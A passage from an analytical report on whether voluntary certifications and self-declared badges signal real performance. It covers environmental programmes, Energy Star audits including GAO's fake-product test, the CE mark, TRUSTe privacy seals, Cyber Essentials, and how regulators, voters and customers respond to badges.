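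A more recent analysis by Ruohao Zhang and Neha Khanna, summarised in Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*, may reconcile some of these results. Across 8,670 plants in 11 industries, average pollution differed little between participants and non-participants. Major polluters that participated cut their emissions compared with similar non-participants, but smaller polluters did not, and some of them polluted more. Zhang and Khanna argue that journalists and campaigners watch the major polluters, which would look hypocritical if they joined and did nothing, while smaller polluters can get good publicity without anyone checking. This fits the evidence from the Global Compact that scrutiny can partly substitute for an audit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a similar pattern in Responsible Care, where membership did least harm at the plants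 that had polluted most.

### The 7.7% and 24% figures

In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007 covering more than 30,000 firms. EPOnline's *Study* reported that non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants overall, and 24% better than participants in programmes where firms monitored themselves.

These percentages compare how much firms improved, not how clean they were, so they do not mean that members pollute 7.7% or 24% more. Darnall and Sides defined performance as a measured change in pollution or in something that contributes to it, including recycling, pollution prevention and time spent out of compliance with the law. A dirty firm that recycles more therefore scores better than a clean firm with nothing left to fix. The figures also blend several kinds of improvement, so they do not correspond to any quantity of pollution.

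The synthesis is also less solid than the number of firms suggests. It pooled nine studies of a handful of programmes, including 33/50, Responsible Care, ISO 14001, a climate programme for electricity companies and a scheme for ski resorts. These studies cannot easily show why one type of programme does worse than another, because self-monitored programmes differ from certified ones in their members, industries and goals as well as in who does the checking. If some of the original studies failed to correct for selection, pooling them does not remove the error.

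The overall direction agrees with many of the individual studies that Griffiths and colleagues review. Ski resorts in the Sustainable Slopes Program performed no differently from other resorts in its first five years. Members of Climate Wise, an energy-saving programme, improved at first, but their advantage disappeared within one or two years. By contrast, members of the Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers did no better than others at the start but made more progress later. A study of only the first few years could have reached the wrong conclusion about either Climate Wise or the Strategic Goals Program.

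### Standards that require an outside auditor

ISO 14001 has produced the most encouraging results. Toffel (2006), in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, compared thousands of American manufacturing plants and found that the standard had attracted plants with better environmental performance, which then improved further after adopting it. Buyers could therefore use certification as evidence of better performance, and adopting the standard seems to have contributed to the improvement. Toffel contrasted this with earlier findings on programmes without verification, and suggested that independent certification may be what such programmes need. But he warned that the size and statistical significance of his results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance.

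Vidovic and colleagues' draft reviews the rest of the evidence on ISO 14001, which is mixed. Potoski and Prakash, whose club theory predicts that audits help, found in 2005 that certified plants reduced their emissions more than others. Russo found that emissions fell the longer a plant had been certified. King and two co-authors, however, found no link between certification and lower emissions, and concluded that certification mainly shows outsiders that a plant is working on its management system. Several early studies with very favourable results relied on questionnaires, so the managers who had chosen certification were probably also judging whether it had worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that the evidence on ISO 14001 in Quebec's pulp and paper industry resembles their own less favourable findings on Responsible Care.

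### Improvements among firms that never joined

All these comparisons will understate what a programme achieved if non-members copied what members learned, or cleaned up because the programme had raised expectations. A related complaint is that statistical corrections can remove part of the programme's effect. This happens, for example, when a programme works partly by getting managers to pay attention to waste and the researcher adjusts for how attentive managers are.

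King and Lenox's data contain a hint of such a spillover. After 1990, firms outside Responsible Care sped up their yearly reduction in emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms that had not joined. But many other things changed in the 1990s, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that any shared know-how should have helped members most, because they attended the meetings.

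Griffiths and colleagues found clearer evidence in Ohio. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative, under which plants set their own five-year goals for reducing toxic releases. Forty-four of them joined, as did nine uninvited plants. Air emissions fell significantly among the invited plants whether or not they joined. Griffiths and colleagues think some firms may have feared that Ohio would impose compulsory cuts if the voluntary ones failed. However, participants made larger cuts than non-participants in emissions that the Clean Air Act already regulated.

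Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing places instead of firms. Bui and Kapon, in a study cited by Griffiths and colleagues, compared states that had voluntary pollution prevention programmes with states that did not. They estimated that the programmes reduced toxic releases at the average plant by 10% to 15%. This approach captures improvements at plants that never joined, but states that set up such programmes may differ from other states in ways that are hard to adjust for.

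Spillovers are a good reason for a government not to close a programme just because members and non-members look alike. But they don't help someone who is using membership to judge a plant's performance. If plants that joined and plants that refused made the same improvements because a letter from the state frightened them, a list of members would not show which plants were cleaner.

### Whether auditing explains the difference

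Findings are most consistent for programmes without outside checks. Their members were usually no cleaner than comparable non-members and did not reliably improve faster, and the EPA's Performance Track fits this pattern. The main exception is the study of accidents, where the company itself bears much of the loss from a failure. Audited programmes have better results on average, and the obvious explanation is that auditing improves members' performance.

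Responsible Care is the best test of that explanation, and its results are evidence against it. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, so its members underwent much the same audits as the plants in Toffel's study, yet their emissions did not measurably change.

Firms joined the two programmes for different reasons. A plant usually sought ISO 14001 certification because it or its customers wanted the certificate. Responsible Care was a condition of membership in a trade association that also lobbied for its members. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89% of the observations of member plants concerned firms that had belonged to the association before the programme existed. Most of these firms had not chosen to take part in the programme, so little can be inferred about them from their participation. On the present evidence, the kind of firm that joins explains more of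 the difference between the programmes than auditing does, though a single programme's experience cannot settle the question.

Penalties may also matter, since an audit deters nobody if getting caught has no consequences. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute has twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute is unusual in having few members, little competition between them and a regulator that could close any of their plants.

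## Testing products and websites that carry a self-declared mark

Studies of factories mostly depend on figures the factories reported themselves. A refrigerator or a website is easier to check because a researcher can buy the refrigerator or visit the site and test it without the maker's help.

Random testing can also estimate how many badge holders fall short of the standard, which membership records like Performance Track's cannot. If a tester picks 100 badge holders at random and 6 fail, the failure rate among all holders is probably between 2% and 13%, whether or not the organiser has noticed any problem. Running the same test on products without the badge then shows whether those with it fail less often.

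### Fake products and the Energy Star label

The EPA created the Energy Star label in 1992 to help buyers find energy-efficient computers and monitors, and later ran the programme with the Department of Energy. By 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models in about 60 product categories. In most categories, manufacturers reported their own energy figures and used the label without anyone checking the figures first.

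GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test of this process. Investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the label before any of their products had been approved. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist, with invented figures that met the programme's requirements.

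The programme approved 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and had not answered the other three applications when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It took longer to approve an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because the energy figures looked plausible and an automated system had handled the application. When a dehumidifier's figures seemed too good, staff emailed the fake manufacturer to check them and approved the product after it confirmed them.

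Only four of the products needed independent verification. Staff rejected a ventilating fan after the testing institute named on the form said it had never tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. For the air cleaner, they accepted an emailed assurance that it met a safety standard and never contacted the laboratory. The programme did not respond to the application for the fourth product, a string of lights. It approved 14 of the 16 products that needed no outside verification and rejected none.

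A manufacturer that invented its figures was therefore almost certain to pass the entry stage. Some forms warned applicants that they could be prosecuted for false statements but cited the wrong title of the US Code, so the threat was not very convincing. The label was still immediately valuable. Real businesses found one of the fake companies on the Energy Star website and asked to place large, recurring orders for its power adapter.

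GAO tested whether a dishonest company could get the label. Its investigators chose the 20 products themselves and did not examine anything on sale, so 15 out of 20 is not an estimate of the share of labelled products that were bad.

### Real products mostly met the standard

A few months earlier, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) had supplied some of the missing evidence. The auditors bought two units of each of 60 labelled models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, tested them. When the early results were better than expected, the auditors added two units of each of 15 models without the label.

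| Product | Labelled units that met the standard | Unlabelled units that met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| DVD and audio equipment | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Computer monitors | 40 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Printers | 38 of 40 | 4 of 10 |

Both failures were units of the same printer model, which took too long to go into sleep mode. In this sample, one self-certified model in 60 failed.

Looking for the label raised a shopper's chance of getting a product that met the standard from 60% to 98%, but it was much less help in finding one of the most efficient products on the shelf. The EPA typically aims to set its standards so that only the most efficient quarter of products qualify, but 18 of the 30 unlabelled units would have qualified too. Two of the ten unlabelled DVD products used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled ones. The DVD standard dated from January 2003, so manufacturers had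 had about six years to meet it.

The auditors chose labelled models that major retailers stocked, which probably favoured established brands, and the 15 unlabelled models were too few for precise comparisons. Even if the 60 labelled models had been a random sample, one failure among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The EPA disagreed with the auditors' conclusions but accepted their recommendation to include unlabelled products in future testing.

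Both investigations can be right, because cheating was easy but most established manufacturers of office equipment apparently didn't do it. One reason may be that competitors can buy each other's products and measure them. After rivals complained about how LG Electronics tested its refrigerators, the Department of Energy eventually ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. A dispute like this can damage an established manufacturer's brand, whereas a company that consists of a website and a mailbox has no brand to protect.

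The EPA's own testing can't have been much of a deterrent. By the end of 2006 it had tested 160 models, when about 44,000 qualified for the label. Testing is also expensive. The auditors spent $489,338, including staff time, or roughly $3,300 for each unit tested.

### What changed when outsiders had to certify

Since 1 January 2011, an independent body has had to certify a product before it can carry the Energy Star label, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). *Green Gatekeepers* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2024) explains that laboratories run the tests and certification bodies review the results. Manufacturers pay the certification bodies directly, so the usual worry about an auditor's independence remains.

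The certification bodies also retest products already on sale. The EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2026) requires them to retest at least 10% of models in many categories. The EPA can nominate up to half of the models each body tests, and the body must choose the rest at random.

In 2023 the certification bodies tested 1,218 models and 94% complied, according to the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). The EPA disqualified 74 models that year. The compliance rate for lighting differed greatly from the rate for all other products.

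| Category | Models tested in 2023 | Models disqualified in 2023 | Disqualified as a share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, light fittings and decorative lights | 132 | 45 | 34% |
| All other products | 1,086 | 29 | 3% |

The shares are approximate because some of the disqualified models had failed tests in an earlier year. The lighting figure may also be inflated if the EPA nominated bulbs it already suspected. But the 94% figure would still have badly misled someone buying a light bulb. The problem was real enough that the agency introduced extra oversight for bulb manufacturers with high failure rates, according to its *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*.

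The 94% under independent certification and the 98% that the auditors found under self-certification come from tests of different products, so the gap does not show that outside checks made things worse. In the categories closest to the auditors' sample, printers and similar machines and displays, three of the 149 models tested in 2023 were disqualified, or 2%. The auditors found one bad model in 60, which is also about 2%. Outside certification does not seem to have changed much among manufacturers that were already honest. It has presumably made it harder to certify bogus products such as GAO's petrol-powered alarm clock, but GAO's test would have to be repeated to confirm that.

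The Trump administration tried to end Energy Star in 2025, but Congress then gave it just over $33 million in dedicated funding. KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) quotes a supporter of the programme who said staff losses had slowed the certification of new products. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA agreed that DOE would take over as lead agency (DOE and EPA, 2026). EPA expects the full transfer to finish by July 2027 (EPA, *ENERGY STAR*, 2026).

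Energy Star certifies energy use, so only part of this evidence carries over to safety. GAO's result carries over best, because an official is no more likely to spot invented figures about fire risk than invented figures about electricity. An outdated safety standard would also let most products qualify, as the DVD standard did.

The high pass rate is a less reliable guide. Safety claims are harder for competitors to check than energy claims. A competitor can measure a printer's electricity use with a meter in an afternoon, but a dangerous fault may appear only when a part overheats after two years. However, a manufacturer is more likely to be sued over a heater that burns down a house than over a printer that wastes a few watts. GAO notes that Consumer Reports and the Department of Energy's inspector general found that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests.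 A product that can detect an energy test could in principle detect a safety test too.

### The CE mark

The CE mark on toys, machinery and electrical goods in Europe relates to safety much more directly, but it is usually not voluntary. European Union law requires the mark on many kinds of product before a company can sell them, and forbids it on products that the relevant laws don't cover. The mark therefore doesn't distinguish one legal kettle from another, though a kettle without it suggests that the seller has broken the law.

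The amount of checking behind the mark depends on the product. For most mains-powered household equipment, the maker assesses the product itself, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the mark, and no outside body has to be involved. A toy maker can do the same if it follows European standards that cover all of the toy's risks; otherwise, an outside body has to examine a sample. The maker of a manual wheelchair can declare conformity itself, but the maker of a pacemaker needs approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has designated to assess such products.

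Shoppers can't easily tell from the mark whether an outside body has checked a product. A four-digit number next to the mark identifies a notified body that checks the maker's production. If a notified body examined only the design, the mark has no number and looks the same as a self-declared one.

Outside approval can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them with a CE mark for years, although the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited its quality system. The audits focused on the company's procedures and records, and nobody tested the implants on sale until French inspectors intervened in 2010.

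Market surveillance finds many dangerous products but does not produce a failure rate for products with the CE mark. The European Commission counted 4,137 alerts in 2024 on Safety Gate, the system through which national authorities warn each other about dangerous goods, the most since the system began in 2003. But the largest group of alerts concerned cosmetics, which do not carry the CE mark. Inspectors also look for products they already suspect, and a rise in alerts can result from more inspections as well as from more dangerous products.

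Official figures don't allow a comparison of self-declared and third-party-certified products, but the testing industry has made one. In the mid-2010s, the International Federation of Inspection Agencies, a trade body now part of the TIC Council, had household electrical goods tested. About one in six of the self-declared products had a safety-critical fault, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those that a third party had certified. The federation's members sell third-party certification, so they had a strong commercial interest in this result.

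The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, but it doesn't prove that certification made the products safer. A company that pays for a certificate it does not legally need may be more careful in general, or may sell more expensive goods. A government that made certification compulsory might not see the same gap, because careless companies would then get certificates too.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

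Website seals provide better evidence, because one researcher ran the same tests on certified and uncertified sites. TRUSTe, the best-known seal company of the 2000s, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal and relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, as did some companies that installed advertising software on people's computers without consent.

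Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked up how about half a million of the web's most popular sites had done in tests by SiteAdvisor, an internet safety company. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave a different email address to every sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. They also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but the ratings came from automated tests, not his own judgement.

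| Sites | Number tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, so the seal was not a reason to avoid a site, but it should have made a well-informed visitor slightly more suspicious.

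One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test than a page of text. Edelman checked this by looking only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The association was about half as strong as in the simplest comparison, but it remained statistically significant. It also held after adjusting for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org.

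TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an earlier version came out, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. But if TRUSTe certified 88 of every 100 applicants and 5.4% of those were untrustworthy, then the untrustworthy share of all applicants was between 4.8%, if every rejected site was trustworthy, and about 17%, if none was. Even the lower figure is almost double the rate among uncertified sites. So, assuming the 12% figure also applies to these popular sites, TRUSTe attracted unusually bad applicants and then failed to screen enough of them out.

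TRUSTe is the clearest measured case of adverse selection in a badge scheme. King and Lenox found a weak effect in Responsible Care, and they relied on firms' own reports. Edelman used direct tests of the harm, compared more than half a million sites, and found that a rival seal with stricter entry rules did not show the same pattern.

A fair objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were judging different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer spyware. In Edelman's example, an address given to the "free gift" site Maxmoolah received 485 emails a week, and the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. Such a site could comply with all of TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. If he is right, the seal may have misled most of the people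 who saw it even when sites followed the rules.

TRUSTe also rarely punished members. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman thinks the seal deteriorated over time. Respectable companies founded TRUSTe and were among its first members, and worse companies later benefited from the trust they had earned. None of the 28 sites on its January 1998 list were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers the whole membership, not just the popular sites. But Edelman had no test results from the 1990s, so he applied recent ratings to the old lists. Some early members may have behaved badly and then reformed or closed, which would make the early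 lists look better than they were.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. In November 2014 it accused the web privacy firm TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified site each year, but the FTC said it skipped more than 1,000 rechecks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out reviews in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

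TRUSTe's seal looked the same on a site it had reviewed the previous month as on one it had not reviewed for years, so an outsider could know little about the checking. The case does not show that the unchecked sites were unsafe.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was the stricter alternative. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its low failure rate is encouraging, but the sample is small. If its 287 sites had been no better than average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and there would still be roughly a 7% chance of finding three or fewer. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though again not statistically significant. The evidence that BBBOnLine's members were better than TRUSTe's is much stronger than the evidence that they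 were better than the web as a whole.

The stricter seal also stayed small. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants. The bureau's less demanding "Reliability" seal had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than those in the privacy programme.

### Cyber Essentials: one scheme with two tiers

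The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, offers a self-assessed certificate and a tested one for the same rules. The rules cover five basic protections against common attacks: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and malware protection. For the self-assessed certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, a senior manager signs it and an assessor reads the answers. For the tested one, called Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also scans the organisation's systems and tests a sample of its computers.

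The government promotes Cyber Essentials by citing insurance data in which organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer claims. If 25 in every 1,000 other policyholders claimed in a year, only 2 in every 1,000 with the controls would. Claims are a better measure than questionnaires because an insurer pays only when something has gone wrong.

The figure still compares organisations that chose the scheme with organisations that didn't. Those that apply may already have had better security, or may be less attractive targets. Many small British organisations also receive insurance automatically with the basic certificate, and some may not think to claim on a policy they didn't set out to buy. A true reduction of well under 92% would still be valuable, but we can't tell its size from the headline figure. The figure also combines the two tiers, so it isn't evidence that a self-assessed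 certificate is as good as a tested one.

The scheme could find out fairly cheaply how often its questionnaires are inaccurate. An organisation has to pass the questionnaire before it can take the Plus test, so a failed test means the answers were wrong or have gone out of date. Organisations that volunteer for testing are probably more confident than the rest, so their failure rate would underestimate the rate for the basic tier. Testing a random sample of basic certificate holders would remove that bias.

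## How regulators, customers and rivals respond to a badge

Most people who act on a badge never see a test of its accuracy. An inspector choosing which plant to visit, a shopper comparing two refrigerators and a company whose competitor has just joined a programme all respond to the badge itself. Their responses determine much of the badge's value to the holder (B in the separating condition) and so influence which firms apply. An unsafe firm gains little from a badge if outsiders reward only safe holders, but as much as a safe firm if they reward every holder.

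### Regulators and firms that report themselves

OSHA's policy exempts VPP members from routine inspections. The EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, includes no such exemption, so it gives a better idea of how inspectors react when they are free to ignore a firm's declaration. The EPA reduces or waives the penalty if a facility discovers that it has broken an environmental law, reports itself, fixes the problem and takes steps to prevent another. The facility must also keep auditing itself systematically. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported themselves under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

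Facilities that reported their own violations received no logo, but they were telling the regulator that they police themselves, which it mostly can't observe. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, argue that this declaration is more credible than most voluntary pledges because it is riskier for a bad firm. Admitting one violation may bring inspectors to the site, where they could find others. However, a firm could also report a missing form to look honest, and the reported violations did include paperwork failures.

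To see what happened after facilities reported themselves, Toffel and Short matched each one with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves. Toffel and Short followed each facility for up to five years and compared how the two groups changed.

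Toffel and Short measured environmental performance by the number of abnormal releases, such as spills and tank ruptures, that a facility reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in a year. This is closer to an accident record than the total pollution figures used in most studies of voluntary programmes. The table shows how facilities that reported themselves changed relative to their matches. A record counted as clean if regulators had not cited the facility that year or in the previous two years.

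| Yearly measure | All that reported themselves | Those with clean records | Those with past citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, which could easily be chance |
| Clean air inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No detectable change |

A typical facility had averaged 1.7 abnormal releases a year, so the 20% fall amounts to about one fewer every three years. Inspectors seem to have reduced their visits to the facilities that improved but not to the others, which suggests they rewarded safety and not just reporting.

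Two things make the result less certain. The evidence that facilities with clean and poor records responded differently is fairly weak for abnormal releases. If the two groups had responded alike, a difference this large would still appear about 6% of the time, so facilities with poor records may have improved a little too. The facilities also report their own releases. More careful records could hide some of the improvement, while managers who see fewer inspectors may feel less pressure to record spills, which would exaggerate it.

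Inspectors already had each facility's compliance record, so they did not rely on the declaration alone. Their opinions of firms that reported themselves also varied. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a self-report as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of such a firm, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. An outsider who knew only that a facility had reported itself would have had a much less reliable guide than the inspectors had.

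In the published version, which is more favourable overall, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that firms which reported themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that the lighter enforcement these firms received was warranted.

But a regulator who rewards self-policing by visiting less often may slowly lose the improvement that justified the reward. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes Short's finding that firms which promise to police themselves comply better, but only under certain conditions, and that watching them is more effective than warning them. An occasional unannounced visit would be a cheap precaution.

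### Sending inspectors to the plants without a badge

A badge can also affect firms that don't have it. Mexico's environmental enforcement agency, PROFEPA, started its Clean Industry Program in 1994 for state-owned plants and opened it to some private firms around 1997. A plant pays an independent company from PROFEPA's list to audit it and makes any changes needed to meet the legal pollution limits. It then receives a certificate and an exemption from inspections for at least two years. The programme therefore uses third-party verification, the highest level of checking. The number of certified plants rose from 228 in 2000 to 2,568 in 2007.

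Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, explain how such a programme could reduce pollution even if the certified plants change nothing. In their model, a plant obeys the law if

cost of complying < chance of an inspection × fine.

PROFEPA can't see what compliance would cost each plant, so it sets a single inspection rate for a whole industry. Suppose an industry has 100 plants, the agency can make 30 visits a year, and the fine is 100. Every plant then has a 30% chance of a visit and an expected fine of 30, so only plants that can comply for less than 30 do so. If 40 of the plants obtain certificates, the agency can spread its 30 visits over the other 60, which raises their expected fine to 50. Plants whose compliance would cost between 30 and 50 now find it cheaper to comply.

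The argument holds only if the plants that get certificates are the ones that can comply most cheaply. Foster and Gutierrez looked for evidence of this in data on 160 manufacturing industries. In the quarter of industries that PROFEPA had inspected most heavily in the early 1990s, 10% of plants later obtained certificates, compared with 3% to 6% in the other quarters. The model fits the overall pattern of inspections, violations and certificates only if the plants with low compliance costs in each industry were the ones that certified.

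The model also predicts that inspections should have increased most in the industries that PROFEPA already inspected heavily, because more plants there had certificates. The raw figures show the opposite. Foster and Gutierrez think errors in the old records explain this, since an industry whose early inspection rate was overstated will later seem to have had a decline. When they corrected for such errors using American inspection rates for the same industries, they found the predicted pattern.

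One study measured pollution using satellite readings of haze over 2,737 Mexican postcodes in 2000 and 2006. Haze fell no faster where more plants had certificates, but it fell faster in places whose industries had the largest increases in inspections. The study estimated that a 10% increase in certification reduced haze by 4.5%, entirely through its effect on inspections.

That figure is shaky because it relies on a corrected estimate of the effect of inspections that is at least 30 times as large as the simple one, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the method. The estimates of certification's own effect are also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable direct benefit. The reasoning about where to send inspectors is more convincing than the figure.

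The Mexican approach also depends on the audit. If PROFEPA had accepted a signed form, a plant facing compliance costs of 80 could have signed it, kept polluting and avoided inspectors for two years. An inspection exemption is worth most to firms that would fail an inspection, so attaching it to a self-declared badge would attract those firms. The approach also needs a regulator that inspects plants and collects fines, because otherwise plants without certificates have no reason to worry.

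### Badges and the demand for new laws

Firms also use voluntary programmes to influence future laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between an industry and the people its pollution affects. Organising a campaign for a new law takes effort, so the industry can prevent one by voluntarily cutting pollution enough that those people no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

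Suppose a new law would bring residents benefits worth 100, and campaigning for it would cost them 40. They would campaign and end up 60 better off. But if the industry voluntarily delivers benefits worth 61, the law would add only 39, which is less than the campaign would cost. The residents then don't campaign and end up 1 better off than if they had, and the industry avoids the more expensive law. However, the residents get much less protection than the law would have given them.

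Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence that firms behave this way. They used growth in conservation groups' membership as a sign of a rising threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their toxic releases. But conservation groups might also have had this effect in other ways, such as complaining to local inspectors or embarrassing individual companies, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

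The good outcome in the example assumes that residents know what the industry has done, but with an unverified badge they may not. If the industry delivers benefits of only 20 but its badge persuades residents that they are getting 61, they still won't campaign. They then have 20, when a campaign would have left them with 60. A misleading badge can therefore harm the public even if nobody buys anything because of it.

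*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper, models boycotts as well as laws. In its model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays, and the harm continues while everyone waits to see whether voluntary measures will be enough.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the political effect directly with survey experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and people who had signed an online petition about climate change.

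The surveys covered six environmental issues, and Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives their exact wording. One question was whether the US government should ban the sale of bluefin tuna. A follow-up was whether people would still want the ban if all tuna companies had voluntarily agreed to stop fishing in part of the tuna's waters. In another version, only half of the companies had agreed. The size of the promise also varied.

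| Proposed law | Weaker voluntary promise | Stronger voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of its waters | No fishing in 40% of its waters |
| Require new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban plastic food and drink containers | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Ban wind turbines where birds may be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

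Relatively modest promises made all three groups less likely to want the stricter law, and some of the promises were very modest. Under one voluntary promise, every car would have had to get 40 miles per gallon, when existing rules already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 by 2020.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A badge that every company holds can't help buyers choose the safest company, but it is the most likely to persuade the public that the industry needs no new law. An industry that mainly wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to set a standard that all its members can meet.

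The surveys asked respondents to suppose that companies would keep their promises, and it is reasonable to want a tuna ban less if fishing has really stopped in 40% of the waters. The experiments don't show how people react to a promise that might be false. They also don't show that voluntary promises lead to fewer laws, since legislators respond to much more than public opinion on a single question. In some cases, a voluntary promise could increase support for a law by convincing people that the problem is real and that companies can afford to fix it.

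### What customers reward

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and a badge usually shows only whether a product meets a threshold. *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde, 2018) examines refrigerator purchases at a large American retailer to see how much weight shoppers gave to the Energy Star label and how much to each model's electricity use.

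Shoppers fell into three broad groups. Some would pay far more for the label than they would save on electricity. Others considered electricity costs but not the label, and the rest seemed to ignore both. Houde concluded that the label served as a substitute for more accurate but more complicated information. That information was available because American law requires refrigerators to carry a separate yellow label estimating their yearly running costs.

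The difference matters most near the threshold. From 2008, a refrigerator had to use at least 20% less electricity than the legal limit to earn the Energy Star label. If the limit for a given size is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, a model that uses 399 qualifies and one that uses 401 does not. Someone who shops by the label treats these two models as very different, although at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour the second costs only 30 cents a year more to run. The same shopper treats the 399 model as equal to one that uses 300, which has the same label but would save its owner about $15 a year.

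In a later paper, *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde found that manufacturers designed many products to just meet the label's requirement and charged more for products with the label. The label therefore gave them a reason to reach the threshold but little reason to exceed it. A safety badge with a single pass mark could similarly lead firms to spend only enough on safety to qualify.

eBay provides good evidence that a tougher threshold can improve a market. In 2009 the company replaced its Powerseller badge with a more demanding one, Top Rated Seller, and many sellers lost their badge. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, compared about 400 categories of goods on the site, some of which the change affected much more than others.

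New sellers entered the more affected categories in greater numbers, and their average quality was higher. Some established sellers also improved their service to keep the badge. A stricter badge can encourage newcomers, even though they don't have one, because it changes what buyers should think of sellers without it.

On a hypothetical site with 100 sellers, 60 are good. An easy badge goes to 50 of the good sellers and 10 of the bad ones. Only 10 of the 40 sellers without it are good (25%), so buyers avoid them. If the site raises the bar so that only the best 25 sellers qualify, 35 of the other 75 are good (47%). Buyers can then trust the badge completely, and they have less reason to avoid newcomers without it, so a good seller can start without a badge or a track record.

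eBay awarded the badge using its own sales records and buyers' feedback, so sellers could not get it by declaring that they qualified. Raising the written standard of a self-certification scheme would not have the same effect if unsafe firms could simply claim to meet the new standard.

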